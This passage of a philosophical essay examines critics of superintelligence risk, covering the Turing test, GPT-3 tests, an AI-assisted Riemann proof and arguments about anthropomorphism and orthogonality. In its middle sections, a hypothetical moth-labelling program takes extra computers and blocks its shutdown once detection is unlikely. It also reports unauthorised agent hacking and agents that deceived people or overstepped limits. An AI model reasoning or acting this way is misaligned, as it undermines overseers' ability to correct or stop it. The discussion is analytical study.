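| "Forget passing the Turing Test" | Floridi, 2023 | Out of date in about two years |
| A chess program plays on while the building burns | Floridi, after ChatGPT's release | Still true of chess programs |

### The aubergine bet

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told an audience at the Aspen Institute that many people in AI thought a computer was close to passing the Turing test "within the next five years". Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if any program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, by July 2018. He wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would take the other side of the bet. No program won the medal. Floridi deserves credit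 for committing to a definite event and date, which few people on either side of the dispute did.

Others before Schmidt had been too optimistic about the Turing test. Alan Turing himself expected a machine to pass by about 2000. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed, but Prescott objected that imitating a child who is writing in a foreign language falls well short of the full test. Floridi, one of the judges, thought some of the humans had failed rather than the machine passed. A BBC journalist had asked "do you believe in God?" and "do you like ice-cream", which a program could answer by tossing a coin.

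The bet was narrow, however. By Floridi's own account, the Loebner entries were not much better than refined versions of ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns in what the user types. Their failures showed that programs of this kind were making little progress, but revealed little about other kinds of research. Prescott made the same inference. He called the test "a demanding measure of human-level intelligence" when properly run, cited a contest judge who thought success was still decades away, and concluded that there was no need to panic "just yet".

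Winning the bet also did not support the claim that a program would "never" pass. It showed only that Schmidt's date was wrong, and the bet would still have been won if a program had passed in 2019.

### What Turing meant by 70 per cent

In the Financial Times, Floridi told readers that a machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from the human "for 70 per cent of the time". Turing's test has no such pass mark. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game in which a man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator has to work out which of them is the woman, and the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. If a man fools interrogators in four games out of ten, a machine has to fool them about as often.

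The 70 per cent comes from later in the same paper, where Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction is separate from the criterion. Floridi therefore treated a forecast as a pass mark, and he also seems to have reversed the figure. Turing expected judges to be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, whereas a newspaper reader would take Floridi to mean that they must be wrong 70 per cent of the time.

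A more charitable reading is that the judge has no idea in 70% of games and guesses. Half of those guesses would be right, so the judge would be right in 30% + 35% = 65% of games, close to Turing's figure. In any case, Floridi and Chiriatti quoted Turing's sentence correctly four years later, and Floridi was right that Turing's date had passed without success.

Researchers now usually compare the result with chance. If judges pick the machine as the human in about half the games, they cannot tell the two apart.

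### Parking spaces, holidays and burning buildings

Floridi supported his claim of "no progress" with an exchange from the Loebner contest. A judge wrote that a car could not fit in the parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program that won that year's consolation prize replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know."

The question was well chosen because grammar alone does not settle what "it" refers to. One has to know that a car does not fit when the space is too small. If "small" is changed to "big", "it" refers to the car instead of the space. A program that only recycles stock phrases can answer correctly only by luck.

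A week later The Next Web published an angry reply, *Just because robots can’t enslave us today* (2016). It said the exchange came from the 2014 contest, not the 2015 one as Floridi had written, and that the same program had scored 107 out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. Much of the article is abuse, and its appeal to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" is the kind of argument Floridi used his turkeys to ridicule. But it rightly objected that one silly answer is thin evidence for calling worries about superintelligence "scientifically unjustified". Language models now routinely answer questions like the one about the parking space.

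Floridi's other examples in the article are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. His claim that "existing" technologies were no step towards full AI was reasonable if he meant those two machines, since IBM had built each for one game. But the neural networks from which today's language models developed also existed in January 2016, so it was wrong as a claim about what AI would be able to do.

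Floridi wrote that his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, would clean better and better but would "never book a holiday for itself with my credit card". That is still true, but the Roomba was a strange example because nobody had suggested that a vacuum cleaner would book a holiday. Companies now offer software agents that can book a trip for a user who asks. These agents do not want a holiday themselves, and if "for itself" was the point of the example, Floridi's claim was about desires rather than abilities.

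Floridi used a similar example in an interview after ChatGPT came out. He said a chess program will beat anyone, but if the fire alarm goes off, the human leaves the building and the program plays on until it burns. The example illustrates well how narrow a chess program is, but it applies less well to a language model, which can discuss chess and also tell its user to leave when the alarm rings. In each of these examples, Floridi draws a conclusion about AI in general from the fact that a machine built for one job cannot do another.

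### Three tests of GPT-3

Floridi and Chiriatti examined a much more general program, OpenAI's GPT-3, to which they had early access. It could continue almost any text a user gave it.

Floridi and Chiriatti call a question irreversible if you cannot tell from the answer whether a human or a machine produced it, just as you cannot tell from a mown lawn whether a person or a robot mowed it. Adding 2 and 2 is an example, because either could answer "4" and either could get it wrong. Other questions, such as how many feet you can fit in a shoe, require an understanding of meaning and context, so you may be able to tell from the answer who or what produced it.

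Then they ran three tests:

- **Mathematics.** GPT-3 correctly solved x + 4 = 10. Given x + 40000 = 100000, it answered 50000 instead of 60000.
- **Meaning.** Asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it produced irrelevant scraps of language.
- **Ethics.** Asked what it thought about black people, it made racist remarks, which Floridi and Chiriatti put down to the human texts it had learned from.

In "GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences" (2020), Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti concluded that GPT-3 was as intelligent as "an old typewriter", and that seeing it as the beginning of general AI was "merely uninformed science fiction".

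There is no reason to doubt the results, but the conclusion goes well beyond them. The article reports that the first GPT model, in 2018, had 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,600 times as many. A handful of failures by one model in a series growing that fast is weak evidence about later models. Failure at arithmetic was also an odd thing to hold against the model. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the machine takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gets the answer wrong by 100, presumably because a person might make the same mistake.

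Elsewhere in the article they were more careful, stressing that semantic questions could identify machines only "until now" and that how much machines could achieve without intelligence was "an entirely open question". They also reported what GPT-3 did well, such as continuing a sonnet by Dante in Italian from its first four lines. Their forecast of its effects has held up well. They expected enormous quantities of cheap text, and writers whose skill would lie in writing prompts and combining the results.

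Floridi was less careful in 2022. He recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours, and wrote that this was the state of AI "today and for any realistically foreseeable future". He referred readers to the Loebner Prize and the Turing test. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

In March 2023 Floridi asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and called its answer "kindly idiotic". He added that he should perhaps say "was", because most such errors soon disappear. But he then wrote "Forget passing the Turing Test", and said that language models were "not a step towards any sci-fi AI".

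### A program passes the Turing test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a test close to Turing's design. As UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* explains, each judge chatted with a human and a program at the same time on a split screen, knowing that one was a machine. After five minutes the judge had to say which was the human. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 students and then with 158 people they recruited online.

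Jones and Bergen told some of the models only that they were taking part in a Turing test. They told others this too, but also asked them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, this time including GPT-5 among the models.

| Program | Persona | Length of chat | Judges chose it as the human |
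|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

With a persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the people it was competing against, and it passed the 70% threshold in the strictest reading of Floridi's version of the Turing test. Without a persona, it fooled judges in 36% of games, which met Turing's forecast of at least 30% but was too low to make it indistinguishable from a human.

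Floridi had complained for years about judges who asked useless questions, and that objection partly applies here. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, and they tended to treat typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. But similar judges identified ELIZA as a machine about four times in five, so poor judging cannot fully explain the result.

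The personas are a more serious qualification. Jones and Bergen wrote them, and Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what appearing human would take. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to remove this help in a Finnish-language test of ChatGPT 5.2. They gave the model the same game description as the human players and let it write its own role. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that Finnish judges would identify the model. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

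This result is less firm than Jones and Bergen's because it rests on only 36 games. Even if the judges' true accuracy was two in three, they could easily have produced a result that counted as a pass. The study is more useful for showing where judges went wrong. Those who relied on style, such as slang or a missing comma, did worse than chance, while those who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not produce convincing answers about fear.

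Passing the test proved less about the machines than Prescott's "demanding measure" would suggest. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did slightly worse, so the test cannot be a good measure of ability. Bergen thinks it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

Floridi had said something similar before any program passed the test, so this was not an evasion. He thought that failing the test shows a machine is not intelligent, but passing it does not show that it is, just as a driver who passes the driving test may still be unsafe. But his 2016 article used the failures as evidence that fear of superintelligence was unjustified, and that premise stopped being true when a program passed. Failing probably also shows less than he says, since a machine could be brilliant at science but unable to pass for a student. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that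 deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and called it "a very strong one".

### From simple equations to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a better measure of ability than small talk, and language models have improved greatly at it since Floridi and Chiriatti's test. In 2020, GPT-3 could not solve x + 40000 = 100000. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude.

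The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. A good formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the true count can stray from that estimate. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

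On the day of his announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September.

Claude had human help finding the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler setting and then steered the search towards another in which a pair of ideas might combine. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion in the later part of the proof. This fits another of Prescott's forecasts quite well. He expected teams of people and AI to outdo either working alone.

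Floridi never said that a machine could not help prove a great theorem. He expected machines to outperform people at more and more tasks, and they have. The problem is that he did not see this as a reason to reconsider his comparison of AI to an abacus.

### Performance and understanding

How well Floridi's claims hold up depends heavily on what they are about. "No program will win this medal by July 2018" is about performance, and anyone can look up the answer. "They do not think, reason or understand" is mostly about what goes on inside the machine. Floridi compares AI with a dishwasher, which gets the plates clean but does not wash them the way he does. No test score could refute the second claim, because he accepts in advance that a machine might match or beat people at any given task without understanding it.

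He may be right. A computer can confirm each step of a 17-million-line proof without understanding any of it, so we can't tell from the proof's correctness whether Claude understood it. "Reason" is harder to judge, because machines now reach correct conclusions through long chains of valid steps, but if reasoning also requires some inner understanding of those steps, the question is as open as it was in 2015.

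Floridi often argued that "machines understand nothing", "so they are not a step towards" something more powerful. No test result could disprove the first claim, so it cannot support a forecast about test results. The second claim is a forecast about what machines will be able to do, and it has fared badly.

Winfield's estimate that machines might need hundreds of years to match human intelligence is also a forecast about performance. It could still prove right, since current systems fall short of people in some ways, but it looks much less likely than it did in 2014.

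### Has anyone met Floridi's condition?

In 2022, Floridi's condition for taking superintelligence seriously was that something in "our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" should make it "even remotely plausible".

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, and research mathematics is one of the hardest. A language model has now made a crucial contribution to solving the field's most famous problem, six years after an earlier model failed at school algebra, and models of the same general kind can converse well enough to pass for a person. After these results from 2025 and 2026, it would be strange to call a machine that surpasses people in the other activities not even remotely plausible.

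Mathematics may be a special case. A computer can check a formal proof, so a machine can discard its own mistakes, but there is no comparable check for running a company or raising a child. This is a good reason to doubt that other abilities will advance at the same pace. Progress might also level off, as it would on Floridi's S-curves. Both points are reasons to think superintelligence is less likely or further away, but neither reduces it to a mere logical possibility.

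Floridi could also defend his position by pointing to the word "understanding". On a strict reading, he was asking for a theory of intelligence that shows how to get from today's models to superintelligence, and nobody has one. But his own example of a possibility worth preparing for was an earthquake in Japan, and people there prepared for earthquakes long before anyone had the theory of plate tectonics, because they had a record of past ones. There is no such record for superintelligence, but there is now a record of machines doing things that Floridi and others had treated as remote.

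Much of this evidence did not exist when Floridi wrote. GPT-3 and Tay were poor grounds for expecting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a sceptic in 2022 could reasonably have asked for more evidence. But Floridi had no grounds for being confident that it would not come.

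## Did the fear depend on mistaking machines for people?

Several critics thought that people feared superintelligence because they anthropomorphized it, meaning that they attributed to it human traits, such as desire, malice or understanding, that it lacks. The critics focused on different traits. Joanna Bryson said that machines have no desires. Mark Bishop, a professor at Goldsmiths in London, said that they understand nothing. Floridi agreed with Bishop and added that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what AI does. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

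### Machines without desires

In *Just an Artifact* (2011), Bryson and Kime trace exaggerated fears of AI to a mistake people make about themselves. For most of history the things most like us were other animals, so people defined humanity by language, mathematics and reason, which other animals lack. A machine that shows any of these then seems human, and we assume it has the rest of human nature too. Since people "infamously desire power", we assume any other intelligent system does too.

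Bryson and Kime think that humans have ambition, love and community along with intelligence at least partly because of accidents of evolution, and that a machine need not have the same combination. Their example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which enjoyed nothing, including the feeling of power that a human player may enjoy. Its program contained no representation of power or of human society, except perhaps the numbers it assigned to pieces and positions.

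Bostrom also thinks that a machine would not inherit human motives. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post that criticises how far people stretch his thesis, quotes him on loyalty to one's group, resentment of free-riders and concern for reputation. He wrote that an artificial mind need not care about any of them, "not even to the slightest degree". Bryson and Kime conclude that a machine would not crave power, but Bostrom worries that it would also lack the motives that keep most people from harming each other.

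Bryson returned to the subject in Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), a podcast interview from September 2023. By then machines could produce fluent language, which makes it more tempting to mistake them for people, because humans evolved to treat language as the sign of a person. She said that language models have nothing like our metabolism or our motivational systems. Solitary confinement is torture for a human, and a dog or a sheep will do almost anything to stay with its group. Being alone does not hurt a robot, even if you can get it to say "I don't like to be alone".

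Bryson concludes that nobody can hold an AI system responsible for anything, because penalties work by threatening people with isolation, disgrace or the loss of money. That is a good argument against treating AI as a moral agent, but it is hardly reassuring about a very powerful machine, since the usual ways of restraining powerful people would not work on it.

In the same interview she said that a language model averages what people have written, performs at about the 80th percentile, and will not discover many new things. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that estimate out of date.

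Bryson and Kime also conceded in 2011 that a programmer can make a system "preferentially select behaviours that give it more power or resources", and that programs can end up doing this without anyone intending it. In Tierra, a simulation of artificial life, programs competed for disk space and processing time. Some internet worms have disabled computers around the world by monopolising their processors. Bryson and Kime rightly wrote that a worm has no intention of beating its rivals, just as a bomb has no intention of flattening a city. But their concession weakens their conclusion, because a program can do harm without intending to.

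### A machine that labels moths

Bostrom framed his two theses so that they would not depend on human motives. A dull example shows how this works.

Suppose a museum has a program that labels photographs of moths. It compares plans and picks the one it expects to produce the most correct labels within a year. It labels 1,000 photographs a day on one computer, and the staff intend to switch it off after 100 days because they need the computer for other work. The program could spend five days getting nine more computers, and it could also spend one day making sure nobody can switch it off. It would label nothing on those days.

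| Plan | Days of labelling | Labels per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only label moths | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Prevent the shutdown | 364 | 1,000 | 364,000 |
| Get more computers | 95 | 10,000 | 950,000 |
| Get more computers and prevent the shutdown | 359 | 10,000 | 3,590,000 |

The program picks the last plan. Its calculations include no term for greed or the fear of death, and it need not consciously experience seeing a moth. The museum loses control of the computers whether or not the program really wants them.

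The example makes other assumptions that matter more than desire. The program must choose by comparing results, it must have options besides labelling, and it must be able to predict that a computer can't label anything after someone turns it off. Deep Blue compared only chess moves, so none of its plans could involve the electricity supply. This explains why it was harmless better than its lack of ambition does. Within the game, a program can learn to value resources without anyone telling it to. For example, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to protect its queen.

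Whether a program has reason to resist shutdown also depends on its goal. If the museum wants exactly 50,000 labels, the program finishes on day 50 and gains nothing by resisting a shutdown on day 100. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that an early shutdown logically sets back any goal that requires the agent to keep running. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid the shutdown, but other considerations may outweigh it.

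One such consideration is the chance of getting caught. Suppose the staff do not mind the extra computers, but there is a probability p that they notice an attempt to block the shutdown and switch the program off before it has labelled anything. Getting the computers and trying to block the shutdown is then worth 3,590,000 × (1 − p) labels, against 950,000 for getting the computers alone. If p is above about 74%, the program leaves the switch alone. The same program with the same goal therefore behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with blocking the shutdown.

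In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion with a more abstract argument. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may not be very useful for prediction, because we can't always tell which options give an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

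Other philosophers are more sceptical. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines informal arguments and mathematical theorems and argues that none establishes a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of self-preservation for many goals does not show that machines would resist being switched off to a catastrophic degree, and that the experimental evidence is still too thin to show it. *The Veto Variable* also reports Gallow's objection that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards such behaviour.

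These objections are serious. The moth program has an incentive to misbehave because the example gives it one, and nobody knows how many real systems will resemble it. But the objections are about how strong and how common the incentive is, and they don't depend on the charge that anyone has mistaken a machine for a person.

### Symbols without understanding

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing is Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shape, copies out the symbols the rules prescribe, and passes them back as answers. The answers are so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules would not understand any either,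 because handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.

Floridi accepts this part of Searle's view, though he does not go as far as Searle in ruling out true AI. In 2023 Floridi wrote that language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts to achieve what people achieve by grasping the meaning. His best illustration is a jigsaw puzzle, which a person solves by looking at the picture and working out which pieces are sea and which are sky. A machine could turn all the pieces face down and fit them together by shape alone.

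The jigsaw illustrates the difference between form and meaning well, but it also shows why that difference may not matter to someone worried about superintelligence, because the machine finishes the puzzle. If it could run a company or break into a bank by the same method, its lack of understanding would not help its rivals or victims. Searle likewise stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument cannot show that a machine's performance will fall short.

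In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a chapter that expands his 2015 essay replying to Hawking, Bishop argues that there will always be a "humanity gap" between the human mind and digital computation. He supports this with the Chinese room and two other arguments.

One of Bishop's arguments, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies", is about consciousness. A computer running a program passes through a series of states. So does a cup of tea, and over a short period one could pair each state of the tea with a state of the program. If passing through the series were enough to produce consciousness, the tea would be conscious too, and so would everything else. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program is conscious. An obvious objection is that the pairing covers only one run with one input. If someone had typed a different question, the computer would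 have gone through a different series of states, suited to that question, but the tea would not have. Even if Bishop is right, though, a machine's lack of consciousness does not limit what it can do.

His other argument, which comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, does concern what machines can do. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is, roughly, that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the set cannot prove. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their minds are not running any such set of rules. Bishop infers that computers lack mathematical insight.

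However, a person can see that the statement is true only if they know that the rules are consistent, and they may not know that if the rules are complicated enough. Gödel's theorem shows that no machine can prove every truth of arithmetic, but it leaves open whether people can, and whether a machine could prove far more than any person. Claude made a crucial suggestion in Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it hard to believe that computers lack insight in any sense that affects their results.

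Bishop also infers that a human working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, so "the singularity will never be televised". Even if this were true, it would not make anyone safe, because the AI could still be far more powerful than the human and might not be on the human's side.

He then asks why a robot that cannot form its own goals would try to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to. The moth program is one answer, because it calculated that collecting computers would help even though nobody had given it that goal.

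Bishop himself provides a better answer, because he rejects the singularity but agrees with Hawking that machines may threaten humanity's existence. He doesn't think they would have to be clever to do it. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print book about flies was priced at $23,698,655.93. Nobody had intended this, and neither program had formed a goal of its own. Bishop calls such behaviour "Artificial Stupidity" and fears something similar from armed robots, such as those that South Korea had installed on its border with the North. A minor incursion might escalate, possibly into a nuclear confrontation, before any human stepped in.

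### Agency without intelligence

Floridi's most distinctive contribution is his thesis that AI is a new form of agency, not of intelligence. The philosopher van Lier, who disagrees with parts of the thesis, quotes its central claim that people have separated the ability to act "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything".

For Floridi, an agent affects its surroundings, learns from the results, and can change its own rules in response. AI falls somewhere between a river, which carves a valley but learns nothing from it, and a person, who learns and also understands. Floridi thinks nothing like AI has existed before. He thinks it can succeed without intelligence largely because people have reshaped the world to suit it. Self-driving cars, for example, rely on satellites and on the white lines painted on roads.

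Floridi has kept to this position as the systems have improved. Public Seminar (2025) introduces a conversation with him on why solving a puzzle is still not the same as understanding it. Moritz College of Law's announcement of his lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI systems as acting effectively and solving problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Floridi suggests that people should ask what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether AI really thinks.

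Asking what a machine can achieve, rather than what it understands, is a good suggestion, but people who worry about superintelligence already do this, and Bostrom defined intelligence in those terms. If we concede the word "intelligence" to Floridi and speak instead of "an agent far more effective than any human in nearly every field", Good's and Bostrom's arguments succeed or fail exactly as before. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* notes that Russell, who signed the warnings, and Floridi, who mocked them, both define AI in terms of agency.

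Floridi's thesis therefore implies that something can bring about results in the world without having anything like a human mind, which is the premise Bostrom's side most needs to answer the charge of anthropomorphism. If anything, the thesis makes the danger easier to imagine, because an agent that understands nothing would not understand why it should stop.

The instrumental convergence thesis can apply to these systems even though Floridi denies that they have intentions. One might argue that without intentions they have no goals for the thesis to apply to, but the moth program only has to select plans by their results, and Floridi's agents already adjust their behaviour based on its results.

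His point about surroundings gives him a stronger defence. If AI succeeds only in places that people have prepared for it, it cannot get far beyond them. This limits a self-driving car much more than it limits a program that works with text and code, because people have already put most of their offices, banks and laboratories online.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of another company, Hugging Face, over several days. Nobody had authorised it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could examine what the agents had done without first settling whether they understood or wanted anything.

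The incident is evidence of goal-directed behaviour that no human had approved, but not of a drive for power. In a progress report that June, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete them (METR, 2026). But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

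### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The most careful philosophical criticism came from Vincent Müller, who had run the expert survey with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon, his colleague at Eindhoven. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and humans would not be able to control it.
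2. Any level of intelligence can serve any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the ability to do everything human minds can do, only better. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes its meaning, the conclusion does not follow.

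They then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout, but this makes the second premise doubtful. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, and a mind that surpassed ours in every respect should be able to do the same.

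If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, the first premise is doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it processes nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account its opponent, its power supply and the rest of the world. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that can take the general's view has more than instrumental intelligence, and there seems to be no reason it would stop short of evaluating its own goal.

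Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. According to people who fear superintelligence, it might think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon say that the line between the thoughts it could and could not have seems arbitrary.

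Bryson thought that the people who feared AI had imagined the machine as too human. Müller and Cannon think almost the opposite, that these people left out the human capacity for moral reflection.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to accept it. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes a person less likely to believe it. In the same way, the Go machine can consider whether anything matters more than winning at Go. It needs a standard of what matters to answer, and its only standard is winning at Go, so it concludes that nothing matters more.

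The same reasoning explains why such a machine would usually keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser would switch to protecting ecosystems only if switching led to more paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

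Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the machine has a stable final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. He also says that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being could discover them, and knowing them would move that being to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers disagree about every part of it. Häggström doubts that it holds but does not rule it out, so he treats it as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe, though not to zero. His own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%.

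Müller and Cannon are right that the second premise is much less obvious when "intelligence" includes everything a human mind can do. But the human example supports them less than it seems to. As they say, people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. Someone who gives up a career to look after a parent is weighing one thing they care about against another, so we can learn little from that choice about an agent with only one goal.

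But real AI systems may not have a single goal. Language models learn from human writing, including much moral argument, and their training rewards several things. They may reflect on their goals roughly as Müller and Cannon expect, and Häggström's single-goal maximiser could be a poor model of them.

But reflection would keep people safe only if it reliably led to goals that leave room for them, and Müller and Cannon do not claim that it would. They even say that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, although they do not advocate the view. Häggström takes a related example from Bostrom. If pleasure were the only thing of value, a perfectly moral machine might turn as much matter as possible, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure. A machine that thinks about ethics would probably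 not fill the world with paperclips, but it could still adopt a goal that leaves no room for people.

The standard argument also doesn't need such a strong second premise. It only needs the claim that a superintelligence might have goals that conflict with human survival, which is much weaker than the claim that any intelligence can have any goal. Müller and Cannon's objection is evidence against the stronger claim but hardly weakens the one the argument needs. They acknowledge that they "could well be wrong somewhere" and that the risk is worth investigating. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, perhaps enough to count as a catastrophic risk. They only deny that a superintelligence would cause that damage.

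### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

Bostrom could state the case without attributing human motives to machines, but others may not have. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers in Fribourg and Karlsruhe, reviewed the academic literature to identify its assumptions. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 items and removed 45 duplicates. They then narrowed the remaining 188 to 110 by reading the abstracts, and to 81 by reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

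They found plenty of anthropomorphism. Many papers treat AI as a rival trying to overtake humans. A "considerable proportion" connect the loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One author expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another divides history into the time before and after machines become self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues object that better performance gives no reason to expect consciousness. Their objection is fair against papers like these, and Bryson's diagnosis also fits them well.

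But some of what Bareis and colleagues count as anthropomorphism is only comparison, such as measuring machines against people in games and benchmarks. Saying that a crane can lift more than a person doesn't imply that it has muscles. They also report that some authors define dangerous AI by its abilities, such as planning, persuasion or hacking. They criticise this as an engineer's view of intelligence, but such a definition avoids attributing a human mind to the machine.

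Bareis and colleagues also limited the review to original articles in indexed journals, which they expected to hold arguments to a high standard. This excluded books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and most of the blogs and commentaries where, they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. It probably missed many critics too, since Bareis and colleagues suspect that critical work tends to appear in smaller journals. The review is therefore better evidence of what indexed journals publish than of the best case for either side. Bareis and colleagues also do not report how many of the 81 papers rely on consciousness or human-like motives, so readers cannot tell how many would need a different argument without those assumptions.

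## Does calling it science fiction or religion refute it?

Some critics thought they could explain the fear of superintelligence without supposing there was anything to fear. In their view, people believed in superintelligence much as others believe in a coming apocalypse, or because they had absorbed too much science fiction.

Floridi developed the comparison with religion at length. He wrote that members of the "Church of Singularitarians" hold three dogmas:

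1. Some form of artificial superintelligence will probably appear in the foreseeable future.
2. There is a major risk that it will dominate humanity.
3. People alive today have a primary duty to make sure that it never appears, or that it is benign if it does.

Floridi thought claims about superintelligence contained a battle of good against evil, an approaching end, a hope of salvation, and an appeal to fear and ignorance. In 2022 he called the resulting debate "a digital opiate for the masses".

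By then Floridi had also loosened the first dogma to the claim that superintelligence was likely "or at least not impossible". He himself accepts that it is not impossible, and only denies that anyone has grounds to expect it. That is an ordinary disagreement about evidence, and calling the other side's view a dogma doesn't help to settle it.

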